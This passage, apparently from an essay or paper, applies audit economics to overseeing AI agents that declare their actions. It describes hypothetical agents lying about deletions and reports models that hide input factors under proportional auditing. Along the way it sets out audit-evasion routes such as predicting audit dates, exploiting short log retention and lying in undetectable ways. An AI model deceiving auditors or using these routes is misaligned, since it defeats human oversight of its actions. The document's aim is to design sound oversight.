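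Reserving large penalties for findings that are almost never wrong, such as EPISTEME's contradictions, is a better way to protect honest agents. In four of Bobadilla and colleagues' 49 recorded cheating runs, the test file was too broken to run, so the agent that changed it may have been repairing it. A penalty for every change to a protected file would punish such repairs. Penalizing only contradictions lowers both *a* and *d*. When *F* is large compared with *G*, this helps if *d* − *a* rises.

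### Small lies and large ones

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) objects to severe punishments for minor offences because a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Economists call the deterrent against committing a larger offence instead of a smaller one *marginal deterrence*.

On the server, let *p* be 0.125 and *d* 0.8, so that a lie has a one in ten chance of exposure. A penalty of 90 exactly cancels the average gain from a lie worth 10, but with the same penalty a lie worth 50 brings an average profit of 36. The deterrent weakens further once the agent has deleted one undeclared file, because it already risks the full penalty, and deleting the rest of the directory adds nothing to that risk unless it makes the lie easier to find.

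Making the penalty proportional to the gain solves this. If *F* is nine times *G*, the required audit rate is 0.125 for lies of every size. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) presents a model that allows such a penalty, equal to a multiple of the payment the agent obtained plus a fixed amount. When the principal cannot tell what the agent gained, it could scale the penalty to the harm done, which is usually easier to see.

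The limit on penalties can leave a large lie profitable. Suppose the agent can lose at most 400. The lie worth 50 then still brings an average profit of 5. An agent choosing between the two lies will prefer the small one only if the penalty for that lie is below 40. But a penalty that low makes the small lie profitable too, so some agents that would have been honest will tell it. Polinsky and Shavell describe this conflict between deterring the worst acts and deterring people from offending at all. Better detection of large lies avoids it. If audits caught the lie worth 50 nine times in ten instead of eight, that lie would no longer be profitable.

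### Paying agents found honest

A principal can also pay a reward *W* whenever an audit finds a declaration true. An honest agent receives it in a share 1 − *a* of its audits. A liar also receives it when the audit misses the lie, which happens in a share 1 − *d*. Comparing the two gives

*p* ≥ *G* / (*dG* + (*d* − *a*)(*F* + *W*)).

The penalty *F* and the reward *W* appear only as a sum, so a reward of 90 has the same effect on the choice between honesty and lying as a penalty of 90, provided the agent cares only about its average payoff and will do the job in any case. The reward matters most when the agent has little to lose. With *F* = 0 no audit rate was enough, but a reward of 90 brings the required rate back to 0.13.

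But the reward costs much more. At that rate an honest agent collects 11.3 per declaration on average, more than the lie was worth. A penalty that deters everyone costs the principal almost nothing, apart from false alarms. In *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010) explain that a principal can reuse a threat as long as people comply, but has to pay a new reward each time. Even so, some of the best audit schemes in economic theory pay people whom an audit clears.

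Rewards and penalties also have opposite effects on participation. When Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov replace the penalty of 1 in their example with a reward of 1, all 1,000 people take part. Of these, 500 obey the rule and 500 break it, compared with 275 and 50 under the penalty. The new violators all have the low benefit. The penalty had kept them out, but without it they gain from taking part even if they break the rule. The inspector also rewards one in four of them by mistake. If the principal rewards each true declaration, an agent can also collect more rewards by splitting one clean-up into 400 single deletions and truthfully declaring each one.

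### What a correction should cost

An agent that departs from its declaration can still tell the principal before anyone checks. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how much a person who admits an offence should pay. In their model, someone who stays silent is examined with probability *p* and pays a sanction *s* if the examination finds the offence. Someone who confesses pays a smaller sum *r* for certain, without being examined.

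An offender confesses if *r* is no more than *ps*. If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, the average penalty for the offence is the same as it was without confessions, so the same people commit it. The authority saves the cost of examining everyone who confesses. If examinations miss some offenders, *r* should equal *pds*. Polinsky and Shavell give an example with a fine of $1,000 and a 10% chance of detection. Charging $99 for confessing makes offenders come forward and barely weakens deterrence.

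Now suppose the clean-up agent has already deleted the undeclared backups. If an audit finds this, the agent loses *G* + *F* = 100. With *p* = 0.125 and *d* = 0.8, its average loss from staying silent is 10. It will therefore correct its declaration if it would lose less than 10 by doing so, including any gain it has to give back.

But the charge should not be much lower. If it were only 2, the agent could lie to get approval, delete the backups, correct the declaration and still gain 8. The charge must be at least *G* to prevent this, and at most *pd*(*G* + *F*) to encourage corrections. Some charge meets both requirements whenever the honesty condition holds. At the lowest sufficient audit rate, only a charge of 10 does, while at *p* = 0.2 any charge from 10 to 16 works.

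A correction filed before the agent departs from its declaration can go unpenalized, because the agent has gained nothing from the old declaration and the new one goes through the usual approval. If deleting the temporary files frees too little space, the agent can stop, declare that it wants to delete the backups too, and let the reviewer decide. A penalty would discourage these corrections, which the principal wants.

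Once an audit has begun, the average loss from staying silent rises from 10 to 80, and the penalty for a late correction can rise with it. Kaplow and Shavell similarly recommend a large reduction in the penalty for people who confess when the police have little evidence, and a small one when the police have a lot.

US tax law has a deadline of this kind. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.6664-2 Underpayment*, extra tax on an amended return counts as if the taxpayer had reported it originally, which removes it from the amount subject to penalties. The taxpayer generally has to file the amended return before the tax authority first contacts them about an examination. The rule does not protect fraudulent positions, so a taxpayer cannot use it to try a fraud and then withdraw it without penalty. The deadline can also pass before the taxpayer hears anything. In one of the regulation's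 examples, the authority demands records of offshore cards from a credit card company, and a cardholder who amends a return six months later is too late. For agents, the equivalent deadline would be when an auditor starts collecting the server's logs.

Corrections can also be false. An agent that deleted customer records might admit only to deleting some old backups. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to offences of different severity and find that only people who admit to the worst offences can go unexamined. Suppose the largest possible sanction is 100, the highest charge for a confession is 10, and examinations never err. The authority then examines 10% of the people who report no offence and 6.25% of those who confess to an offence with a charge of 4.

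Some agents will stay silent even at the right average charge. An agent may not know that it did anything undeclared, or it may know that its lie is unusually hard to find, for example because it overwrote files in place and the auditor compares only file names. If *d* for that lie is 0.2, the average penalty for silence is only 2.5, so the agent will not confess when confessing carries a charge of 10.

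The same reasoning covers accidents, such as when Claude Code followed pointers and deleted the developer's files. Kaplow and Shavell show that people will report accidental harm under the same condition, *r* ≤ *ps*, and that the prospect of the charge still gives them a reason to avoid risky acts. Here, the risky act would be deleting files without first checking for pointers. Polinsky and Shavell point out that early reports can also limit the damage, as when a firm reports a toxic leak in time to contain it. Deleted files may be recoverable for only a short time, so there is good reason to charge less when an accident is reported quickly.

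Handling corrections also takes time. With *p* = 0.125 and ten minutes per audit, each correction saves the principal an average of 1.25 minutes of auditing. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, this saving outweighs the extra paperwork only if processing a charge takes less than about a minute and a half. Software will therefore have to process the corrections, unless early warnings are valuable in themselves.

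## Which declarations to audit

On the server, an agent can gain by falsely declaring "small effect" but not by falsely declaring "large effect". The honesty condition therefore sets a minimum audit rate for "small effect" declarations and requires no audits of "large effect" ones. Economists reached the same conclusion about firms and taxpayers, though it may seem backwards to anyone used to checking whatever sounds most dangerous.

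### Low reports and constant payments

Townsend first worked out which reports to audit when each report is either always or never audited. In his contract between a firm and its investor, the firm must pay the same amount for every return that isn't audited. If the payments varied, the firm would report whichever of these returns had the lowest payment, and nobody could contradict it. For a return that is audited, the firm must pay less in total, including the cost of the audit, or it would never report that return.

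Under further assumptions about audit costs and attitudes to risk, the best contract requires audits only for returns below some level. This resembles an ordinary loan. The firm repays a fixed sum without an audit unless it does badly and defaults, in which case the lender audits it and receives less.

For AI agents, the constant payment means the principal must treat all unaudited declarations alike. If it approves "deletes 10 files" faster than "deletes 400 files" and audits neither, every agent will declare 10. Any declaration that gets better treatment must have some chance of being audited.

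Firms can be kept honest without auditing every low report, as Townsend shows in a second model with random audits. Suppose a firm with a return of 100 owes 60. It would owe only 20 if it reported a low return, but it loses everything if an audit catches it lying. The firm keeps 40 if it reports honestly. If it lies, it keeps 80 without an audit and nothing with one, so auditing half of the low reports is enough to make lying no more profitable on average. A firm that dislikes risk would stay honest at an even lower audit rate. Townsend considered this a major criticism of his result for non-random audits. He thought it plausible that a higher reported return should never make an audit more likely, but he did not prove it.

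### Audit rates that fall as reports rise

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, proved it for agents that care only about their average payoff. In their model, a principal, such as a tax authority, wants to collect money from an agent whose wealth it does not know. For each level of wealth the agent might report, the principal sets a payment, a probability of an audit, and a different payment that applies if an audit confirms the report. Audits never err, the agent cannot pay more than it has, and the principal never pays the agent a net sum. Without that last limit, the principal could save on audits by offering honest agents a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

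Border and Sobel then look for schemes that raise a given revenue without unnecessary auditing. In all such schemes, the payment due rises with reported wealth and the audit probability falls. The principal never audits the highest report. In their example, half of the agents have a wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3, and an audit costs 1. The scheme that raises the most revenue after audit costs is:

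| Reported wealth | Payment due | Audit probability | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | No audits |

An honest agent with wealth 3 keeps 0.8. If it claims to have 2, it keeps 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses everything, which also averages 0.8. If it claims to have 1, it keeps 2 with probability 0.4, which again averages 0.8. The lowest report saves a liar the most money, so it needs the most audits.

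The scheme also gives rebates. An agent that truthfully reports 2 hands over everything it has but gets it all back if the principal audits it, and pays 1.6 on average. The principal could collect the same average amount with a flat charge of 1.6, but then an agent with 3 could report 2 and keep 1.4 whenever it wasn't audited. Charging more and refunding truthful agents when they are audited makes this lie less profitable, because liars never get the refund.

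A principal could do something similar without money. For an agent that declares "small effect", the principal could start with a low limit on deletions per hour and lift it once an audit finds a declaration true. Honest agents would then benefit from audits, although less so if false alarms were common.

The economists Mookherjee and Png studied agents that dislike risk. Discussing that work, Border and Sobel explain that such agents, if honest, still prefer to be audited, and that reports with lower payments due still need more audits. But taking everything and sometimes returning it is generally no longer best, because it makes an honest agent's income too uncertain. Border and Sobel also did not know whether the payment due still rises with wealth when agents dislike risk. It is therefore safer to audit most often the declarations that get the best treatment, whether they describe large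 or small quantities.

### Audits of harmless-sounding declarations

A taxpayer may be tempted to report a falsely low income because it reduces the tax bill. Similarly, an agent on the server may be tempted to declare a falsely small effect because it avoids waiting for a reviewer. Border and Sobel find no reason to audit a report that nobody would want to make falsely. By that reasoning, declarations of a large effect don't need auditing, since an agent with a small job has no reason to make one.

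In other settings the tempting claim is a high one, and the audits move with it. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider students who report their own scores in a home exam, while a teacher can retest some of them. The teacher sets a cutoff, say 0.6 out of 1. Anyone who claims 0.6 or less gets 0.6 without a retest. If the worst grade is zero, the probability of a retest for a higher claim is

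(claim − 0.6) / claim.

A student who claims a score of 0.8 is retested with probability 0.25, and one who claims 1 is retested with probability 0.4. Either way, a liar averages 0.6, which they could have got by admitting to a low score. Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme gives more accurate grades with fewer retests, as long as honesty is always a best choice and honest students never lose by it. As in Townsend's contract, everyone who is certain not to be checked gets the same treatment.

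Now suppose that honest agents on the server would declare 900 of 1,000 actions small and 100 large. As before, a lie gains 10, the penalty is 90 and audits catch 80% of lies, so the required rate is 0.125. At ten minutes each, the principal needs about 113 audits of "small" declarations, or 19 hours. It could use a similar amount of time in other ways:

| Audits | Audit rate for "small" | Average profit from a lie |
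|---|---|---|
| 113, all of "small" declarations | 0.125 | 0 |
| 113, spread evenly over all 1,000 declarations | 0.113 | 1 |
| 100, one for each "large" declaration | 0 | 10 |

Auditing only the "large" declarations does not deter false declarations, because an agent can avoid every audit by declaring "small". A principal may still have good reason to look closely at large actions, since they can do more damage and an honest agent may be mistaken about them. But the reviewer can examine a large action before approving it.

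In Border and Sobel's tax example, nobody has more than 3, so the highest report cannot conceal anything. On the server, though, an agent that plans to delete both the old backups and customer records might be tempted to declare only "deletes the old backups", which a reviewer might approve. That declaration therefore needs its own audit rate, even though it goes to a reviewer. The principal can safely leave a declaration unaudited only if it could not hide anything worse, as with "may delete anything on the server".

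### Letting the agent's own account guide the audits

An auditor with little time might look first at whatever the agent describes as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* examines the incentives this creates. In its verification game, a language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced the answer. These parts, or *factors*, might be paragraphs of a text or numbers in a maths problem. The auditor can check only some of them. It checks a factor by altering that part of the input in several ways, asking the question again each time, and seeing how often the answer changes.

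For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read about a job interview in which Helen failed the maths questions and John did well, and had to say who was good at maths. It answered "John" and rated the influence of gender at zero, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the candidates' gender.

For each factor checked, the model loses the squared difference between its rating and the measured result. If *q* is the factor's true influence, *r* the model's rating and *n* the number of reruns, its average score is

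−(*r* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*.

The last term is the random error from using few reruns, and the rating does not affect it. So if the auditor chooses factors without regard to the ratings, the model scores best by giving the true influence, *r* = *q*.

Checking factors in proportion to the model's ratings removes this incentive to be honest, because even an honest model loses points to random error on each check. Suppose two factors each have an influence of 0.5, and the auditor has time to check one of them with three reruns. An honest model scores −0.083 on average, while a model that rates both factors at zero is never checked and scores 0.

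A bonus for each factor that the model reports and the auditor checks leads the model to exaggerate instead. With the bonus the researchers chose, the best rating for a factor that had no influence is around 0.39.

The researchers solve this with an *audit floor*, a part of the audit budget that the auditor spends regardless of what the model reported. They prove that there is always a floor above which full honesty scores better than rating everything at zero. In the example with two factors, the floor has to exceed 25% of the budget. At 25%, the average penalty for hiding both factors is also 0.083.

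The size of the floor depends heavily on the factors. When all factors have the same influence, the researchers' formula for the threshold simplifies to

(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + *nq*).

With three reruns, the threshold is under 4% for factors with an influence of 0.9 but 75% for factors with an influence of 0.1, so a model with many weak influences could gain by hiding all of them even with a floor of 10%. More reruns lower the threshold.

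The theorem also compares honesty only with hiding everything. It does not rule out that a model could do better by hiding some factors or by understating them. To test this, the researchers simulated an agent that calculates its best report, using measurements from 4,000 answers by five language models to questions on four benchmarks. The results were:

| Audit rule | Factors the simulated agent reported truthfully |
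|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% |
| In proportion to the ratings, with a bonus | 36.5% |
| In proportion to the ratings, with a 10% floor | About 98% |
| Independent of the ratings | 100% |

The 63.1% figure probably makes proportional auditing look better than it is. With the bonus, the agent exaggerated exactly 63.1% of the factors, and the researchers describe these as having had no influence. If these are the same factors that the agent reported truthfully under proportional auditing, its truthful reports were all correct ratings of zero, and it hid every factor that mattered. The 10% floor worked equally well with two other scoring formulas, so its success does not depend on squared differences.

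These percentages describe a simulated agent that calculates perfectly. The researchers also told the five language models to maximize their reward and had them choose among ready-made reports, including an honest one, one that rated everything at zero and one that rated everything highly. When the average reward appeared next to each report, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide everything under proportional auditing and to be honest under independent auditing. When they had to work out the rewards from a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less and chose the honest report much less often.

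So the models could follow an incentive that someone had calculated for them, but they were worse at working it out themselves. Repetition with feedback seems to help them do so. In a game of 20 rounds, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hid more under proportional auditing, and the difference appeared early. In both experiments the prompt told the models to maximize their reward, so the results do not show how often a model would hide something without that instruction.

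The experiments also tested explanations of answers rather than declarations of actions. An auditor can repeat a question with one part changed, but it cannot delete a directory again to see what would have happened. The stakes also differ, because a model that hides a factor in the verification game only avoids a small loss from random error, while the clean-up agent gains approval for something the reviewer would have refused.

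That difference affects how large the floor must be. If the principal on the server spread 10% of its 113 audits evenly over all 1,000 declarations, each declaration would have about a 0.011 probability of being audited. With a penalty of 90, that would deter only lies worth less than about 0.8. The lie worth 10 would remain profitable for any agent that found a wording the other 90% of the audits never covered. A floor on the server must therefore satisfy the honesty condition by itself for any declaration that the rest of the budget might miss.

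### When the principal can only refuse or take back

A principal may have no way to fine an agent. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a principal with one thing to give, such as a grant, and several agents that want it. Each agent knows how much the principal would gain by choosing that agent. The principal can check a claim at a cost, and the worst it can do to a liar is give the grant to another agent.

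The best scheme has a favoured agent and a threshold. Suppose agents A, B and C all want the server's only maintenance slot tonight. A is the favoured agent, a check costs 2, and the threshold is 8. If B claims a value of 7 and C claims 9, subtracting the cost of a check leaves 5 and 7. Both are below the threshold, so A gets the slot and the principal checks nobody. If C claims 12 instead, subtracting the cost leaves 10, which is above the threshold. The principal then checks the agent with the highest claim, which could be A, and gives it the slot only if the claim is true.

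This scheme calls for at most one check, which the principal always carries out when it is called for. The honesty condition also requires this, because with no penalty and no detection errors the required audit rate is 1. The principal saves effort by skipping the check when no rival seems good enough to justify it. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the principal should tend to favour an agent that takes a lot of effort to check, or one whose value is likely to be high or varies little.

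Here the principal checks before it gives anything away, as the reviewer on the server does. A principal that audits after the action can often take back only part of what the agent gained. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) analyses prizes whose winners face such limited penalties, and *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (Li, 2017) adds a cost for each check.

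Li shows that weak penalties limit how differently the principal can treat different claims. Suppose that a liar who is caught loses 60% of the prize's value, for example by losing its job some time after being hired, and keeps the other 40%. Even if the principal checks every winner, an agent with the worst claim has no reason to lie only if the best claim is at most 2.5 times (1 divided by 0.4) as likely to win. If the best claim were 3 times as likely to win, the agent would do better by lying and accepting the penalty.

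The principal then has to give up some of its ability to choose the best agent. If there are few agents, it can still choose the one with the highest claim if that claim is above a threshold, and otherwise pick at random. With more agents, it also has to pick at random among those with the very highest claims. With a large number, it should shortlist all agents with claims above a threshold and some with claims below it, choose one from the shortlist at random, and check that agent only if its claim was above the threshold.

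On the server, the equivalent is to make "small effect" declarations less attractive. If the penalty is only 10, deterring a lie that gains 10 requires an audit rate of 0.625, or 563 audits of the 900 "small" declarations. If the principal holds each of these actions for a while before approving it, so that a lie gains only 5, the required rate falls to 0.417, or 375 audits. The hold also delays every honest agent with a small job.

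### A fixed number of audits for many agents

So far we have assumed that the principal can run as many audits as it needs. If the number of audits is fixed, the agents affect each other, because each additional "small" declaration makes the others less likely to be audited.

Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action and the principal can carry out 113 audits. If the 100 agents with large jobs are honest, the audit rate for the 900 "small" declarations is 0.125, and an agent gains nothing by lying. If all 100 lie, the principal has to spread the same audits over 1,000 "small" declarations. The rate falls to 0.113 and each liar gains 1 on average, so an agent has an incentive to be honest only if the others are honest too.

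*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* gives a general formula for the audit budget above which this problem disappears. The threshold is an agent's gain from making the best-treated declaration instead of the second-best, divided by a liar's loss from being audited, times the number of agents. At or below this budget, whatever audit policy the principal chooses, there is an equilibrium in which every agent makes the best-treated declaration, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own. On the server, an audited liar loses 80 on average, after allowing for the lies that audits miss, so the threshold is 10/80 × 1,000 = 125 audits.

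A principal that can carry out slightly more than 125 audits can keep the audit rate above 0.125 even if every agent declares "small". If the agents respond by being honest, it needs only about 113 audits. The other 12 or so are a reserve that makes the threat credible. This reserve may matter more for AI agents than for taxpayers, because many copies of one model with similar instructions could well arrive at the same lie.

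If the budget is too small to deter every lie, the principal can use it to minimize the gain from the most profitable one. Suppose there is also a "medium effect" declaration with a quick check, and that a false one gains an agent 4. Honest agents would make 700 "small", 200 "medium" and 100 "large" declarations. The principal should use its first 52 audits on "small" declarations, because until then a false "small" remains the more profitable lie. After that it should divide its audits between "small" and "medium". About 98 audits deter both lies, and none should go to "large" declarations. With only 50 audits, all on "small", the most profitable lie gains an agent 4.3 on average. Auditing "small" and "medium" declarations at the same rate would raise that to 5.6.

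When agents ask for an amount of something, the principal can also adjust how much it gives them. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers a regulator that hands out emission permits and can audit only a fixed number of firms. A firm that asks for no more than a basic amount receives that amount without an audit. Firms that ask for more enter a pool for random audits, and those with larger requests are more likely to be audited. An audited firm gets everything it asked for if it was honest and nothing if it lied. An honest firm that is not audited gets less than it asked for.

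This works like Border and Sobel's rebate, but without money. When an agent requests access to many directories, a principal could grant access to some at once and to the rest after an audit. Brzustowski and Erlanson also find that the regulator should leave some audits unused when few firms make large requests, since auditing modest requests would achieve nothing.

Deterring every lie may not be worth the auditing it takes. In one three-type example from *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, when most agents could truthfully make the claim that got the best treatment, the principal did better by letting everyone make it. If 990 of the 1,000 actions on the server were actually small, deterring ten lies would take 124 audits, or about 21 hours. Those audits are worthwhile only if an undeclared large action causes more than about two hours of damage on average.

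## When to audit over a long series of actions

An agent that cleans a server every night makes hundreds of declarations a year. Suppose the auditor picks declarations at random with probability *p*, and an audit always exposes a lie. The chance of catching at least one of *k* lies is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each action has a probability *p* = 0.05 of being audited, the chance of exposing at least one lie is 5% when the agent tells one lie, 40% when it tells ten and 95% when it tells sixty. If an audit detects a lie with probability *d* = 0.8, *pd* replaces *p*, and the chance for sixty lies falls to 91%. This assumes that each audit has an independent 80% chance of success. If audits instead always detect most kinds of lie but never detect one kind, such as lies about overwriting files in place, an agent can tell that kind of lie sixty times without being exposed.

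Lying can still benefit an agent that has a high chance of eventually being caught. If the penalty covers only the declaration that the auditor checked, the agent can expect to gain as much from the sixtieth lie as from the first. With an audit probability of *p* = 0.05 and perfect detection, the penalty still has to be 19 times the gain from each lie to remove the incentive to lie.

Repeated lying works against an agent when one detected lie leads the auditor to recheck everything before it. Suppose each lie gains 10, and on the first detection the principal takes back all the earlier gains and imposes a single penalty of 90. An agent that tells sixty lies then loses 58 on average, but one that stops after ten still gains 24 on average because it has less to lose. Rechecking therefore limits how long an agent keeps lying but doesn't stop it from starting, and it works only if the records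 of earlier actions are kept.

Random audits give little protection against a single decisive lie. If each action has a 5% chance of being audited (*p* = 0.05), an agent that behaves well for a year and then lies once to delete the customer records has a 95% chance of escaping an audit. If an agent that is caught loses its gain and at most 400 more, this audit rate deters only lies worth about 21 or less. A reviewer therefore has to check an action like this deletion before it runs.

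### Fixed and random timing

An auditor who checks every eighth "small effect" declaration has an average audit rate of 0.125, enough to deter a lie worth 10 when the penalty is 90 and *d* is 0.8. But an agent that keeps track of the pattern knows that seven of every eight declarations won't be checked. The honesty condition has to hold for each declaration, given what the agent knows when it makes it. The auditor can meet this condition by deciding at random whether to check a declaration after the agent has filed it.

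Economists who study the timing of inspections have mostly asked a different question, which is how to keep an agent working when nobody can see its effort. Ahmadzadeh (2026) recounts in *Trust with Evidence* that predictable inspections are best for innovation, where effort brings breakthroughs, and random ones are typically best for maintenance, where effort prevents breakdowns.

Suppose an agent has to keep a server running, and an inspection reveals any past idleness and ends the job. A diligent agent keeps the server up. If the agent is idle, the server has an even chance of failing each day, which also ends the job. An inspection at the end of day 2 catches an idle agent only if the server is still up, and the probability of that is 1/4. If the principal instead tosses a coin to decide whether to inspect at the end of day 1 or day 3, the probability of catching an idle agent is the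 average of 1/2 and 1/8, or about 0.31. The principal still inspects a diligent agent once, on the same average date, but is more likely to catch an idle one.

The idle agent expects the job to end soon anyway, so it is in effect impatient. Moving a punishment one day closer therefore increases its expected loss by more than a one-day delay would reduce that loss.

Now suppose the agent is looking for a bug, and the job ends when it finds one. A diligent agent has an even chance of finding the bug each day, while an idle agent never finds it. Because an idle agent will still be there on day 1, 2 or 3, the coin toss deters it no more than a fixed date does. But the toss costs the principal more, because the principal more often pays to inspect a diligent agent. Such an agent is still searching at the end of day 2 with probability 1/4, and on the randomly chosen day with probability 0.31.

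If a coin toss decides whether to inspect on day 1 or day 3, an agent that isn't inspected on day 1 knows that the inspection will come on day 3. The best random schedule for maintenance keeps the chance of an inspection constant, so the agent learns nothing about when the next one will come as time passes. Fixed and random dates work equally well if idleness doesn't change how long the job takes and an inspection reveals all past idleness. If the traces of idleness fade, an agent can pass an inspection on a known date by working hard just before it, which favours random timing.

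*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies inspections that reveal only a firm's current quality and make it public. Quality switches between high and low, and effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when customers think its quality is high. It keeps making an effort only if the next inspection is always soon enough, after discounting for delay and for the chance that quality changes before then.

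Suppose this combined discount rate is 1 per year, and the firm works only if the next inspection is worth at least half as much to it as an immediate one. By the formulas of Varas and colleagues, fixed inspections must then come every 0.69 years, but random ones only once a year on average. Under a fixed schedule, the firm's motive to work is weakest just after an inspection. Inspections must be frequent enough to keep it working then, which makes them more frequent than necessary at all other times.

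A principal that mainly wants to know a firm's quality should inspect at fixed intervals. An inspection a week after the last one reveals almost nothing, because quality has hardly had time to change. A principal that mainly wants the firm to make an effort should inspect at random. For a principal that wants both, the best policy can be a mixture. After each inspection, the principal leaves the firm alone for a set time. When that time is up, it inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random, at a constant rate.

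These models are about effort, and only part of them applies to declarations. Each declaration has its own entry in the journal, so an audit on a known date can still cover any declaration from the past month. The auditor can work every Friday, as long as the agent can't predict which entries the auditor will choose. But the date does matter when evidence disappears. If the server keeps its deletion logs for only a day, an agent that expects a Friday audit can lie about deletions from Monday to Wednesday without being caught.

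The argument about information applies more directly here. A principal who wants to know how accurate an agent's declarations are should audit after something has changed, such as the model or its tools.

### Nursing homes between inspections

Field evidence on predictable inspections is rare because regulators usually see how a firm behaves only while they are inspecting it. US nursing homes are an exception because they report daily staffing from payroll records, and government data show when patients die. State inspectors arrive unannounced, but they must visit each home at least every 15 months and average about one visit a year. As a result, 74% of inspections fall between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one.

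Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, combined staffing from 2017 to 2019 with measures of care, such as the use of antipsychotic drugs, into an index of effort. They compared each nursing home with itself at different times between inspections, allowing for changes that affected all homes in a given week. Effort was above its mid-cycle level for about 20 weeks after an inspection, a period in which inspectors may return to check whether the home has corrected its faults. It then stayed low until the next inspection became likely, when it rose again.

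Patients' survival over four weeks followed the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort was associated with 5.4% lower mortality. This does not seem to be because the patients were healthier, since survival predicted from their records before admission barely changed over the cycle.

Effort rose quickly when the risk of inspection went from very low to moderate, and more slowly after that. Spreading the same risk evenly over the year should therefore produce more effort in total. Gandhi and colleagues built a model of the homes' choices to estimate how much:

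| Timing, with the same number of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Share of uncertainty about quality removed |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 886 | 56.3% |
| Fully unpredictable | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fully predictable | 771 | 56.3% |

Making inspections unpredictable would save as many additional lives as doing 10% more of them. In the first version of the paper, Gandhi and colleagues estimated 12%. They observed the cycle in staffing and survival, but their figures for other schedules come from simulations because no home in the data faced a fully random schedule.

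The homes relaxed because they could predict inspections from the regular intervals, even without a leaked date. An AI agent could predict its next audit the same way if it can read the dates of past audits in its own memory or its server's logs.

### Schedules that respond to the record

So far the audit rate has not depended on the agent's past declarations or the results of earlier audits. Ravikumar and Zhang (2011), in *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance*, derive a schedule that depends on both. In their model, a taxpayer starts with a low income and switches permanently to a high income at a random time. Only the taxpayer can see the switch. The tax authority promises no audits until the taxpayer has reported a low income for a certain length of time. After that, it audits at random, at a constant rate. When an audit confirms the low income, the cycle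 starts again.

The authority doesn't need to audit during the quiet period because it has another way to discourage lying. It steadily worsens the terms for anyone who keeps reporting a low income, so hiding a rise in income costs more the longer it goes on. This also hurts honest taxpayers whose income really is low, slightly at first but more over time. An audit lets the authority restore good terms to a taxpayer who was telling the truth, and eventually that is worth the cost of the audit.

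On the server, the principal could gradually lower the deletion limit of an agent that always declares "small effect", and raise it again after a clean audit. But it should not copy the tax model's quiet period. High income is permanent in that model, so an audit will still find a lie that began in the quiet period. However, an agent that deletes the backups in the quiet period and makes only true declarations afterwards would pass any audit of its recent declarations.

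In other models, the principal should check an agent less often as its record improves. In Lukyanov's *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (2025), the principal does not know whether the agent is always honest or lies when lying benefits it. Each clean check makes it more likely that the agent is always honest, so the principal checks less often. Periods without a check add nothing to the agent's reputation, since nobody saw what it did.

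Ahmadzadeh's principal has no such doubt about the agent's character. In the main example, a visa officer has to put in effort to read applications properly and also prefers one of the two decisions, whatever the file says. The immigration authority pays a fixed wage and can audit files, lighten the officer's workload or dismiss the officer. Each audit that confirms good work brings a lighter workload closer, which gives the officer more to lose from dismissal and lets the authority audit less often. Promising a single reward therefore reduces the auditing needed in every period before it. The authority audits both decisions at first and later only the one the officer prefers, just as the principal on the server should audit "small effect" declarations.

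An end date also changes what an agent loses if it is caught lying. In *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, Li and Libgober (2026) model an agent that examines one project per period. The agent wants the principal to choose any project, while the principal wants a good one and can choose only once. The agent knows each project's quality, and the principal can check it at a cost. When that cost is low and there is plenty of time, the principal should accept only projects that the agent calls good until a deadline, and then accept whatever project is available. If a check exposes a lie, the principal never chooses a project.

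Suppose one project in five is good and worth 1 to the principal, and the rest are worth nothing. Each check reduces the principal's payoff by 0.75, and both sides discount payoffs by 10% per period. Under Li and Libgober's formulas, the deadline is then period 10. The principal checks a claim that a project is good with probability 0.34 in the first period, 0.29 in the fifth, 0.10 in the ninth and zero in the tenth. As the deadline approaches, an honest agent gets closer to guaranteed acceptance. An agent caught lying would lose that, so the threat of a check deters lying more and the principal can check less often.

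The pattern can reverse if time is short and a bad project is worse for the principal than none, because the principal then won't accept just any project at the end. An agent with a bad project in the last period has no future acceptances to lose by claiming it is good, so the principal may have to check every claim. An AI agent on its last task is in much the same position, so the audit rate should rise for that task, whatever the agent's record.

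An agent can also report its own failures, and *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) shows how inspections can respond. In its model, the agent tries to comply with a standard but can fail despite its best efforts. The principal inspects at regular intervals while the agent reports compliance. When the agent reports a failure, the principal stops inspecting and the agent pays a steady fine until it reports that it has fixed the problem. Inspections aren't needed during that time because the agent has no reason to fake a failure and pay the fine.

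The agent also pays a one-off charge when it first reports the failure, which is smaller if it reports early. Without this discount, the agent might stay silent and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection. On the server, an agent could report that its clean-up script has started to delete files outside the temporary directories. The principal would then stop auditing the agent's declarations and send every action to a reviewer until the script works again, with the extra delay replacing the fine.

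### Trusted agents and larger temptations

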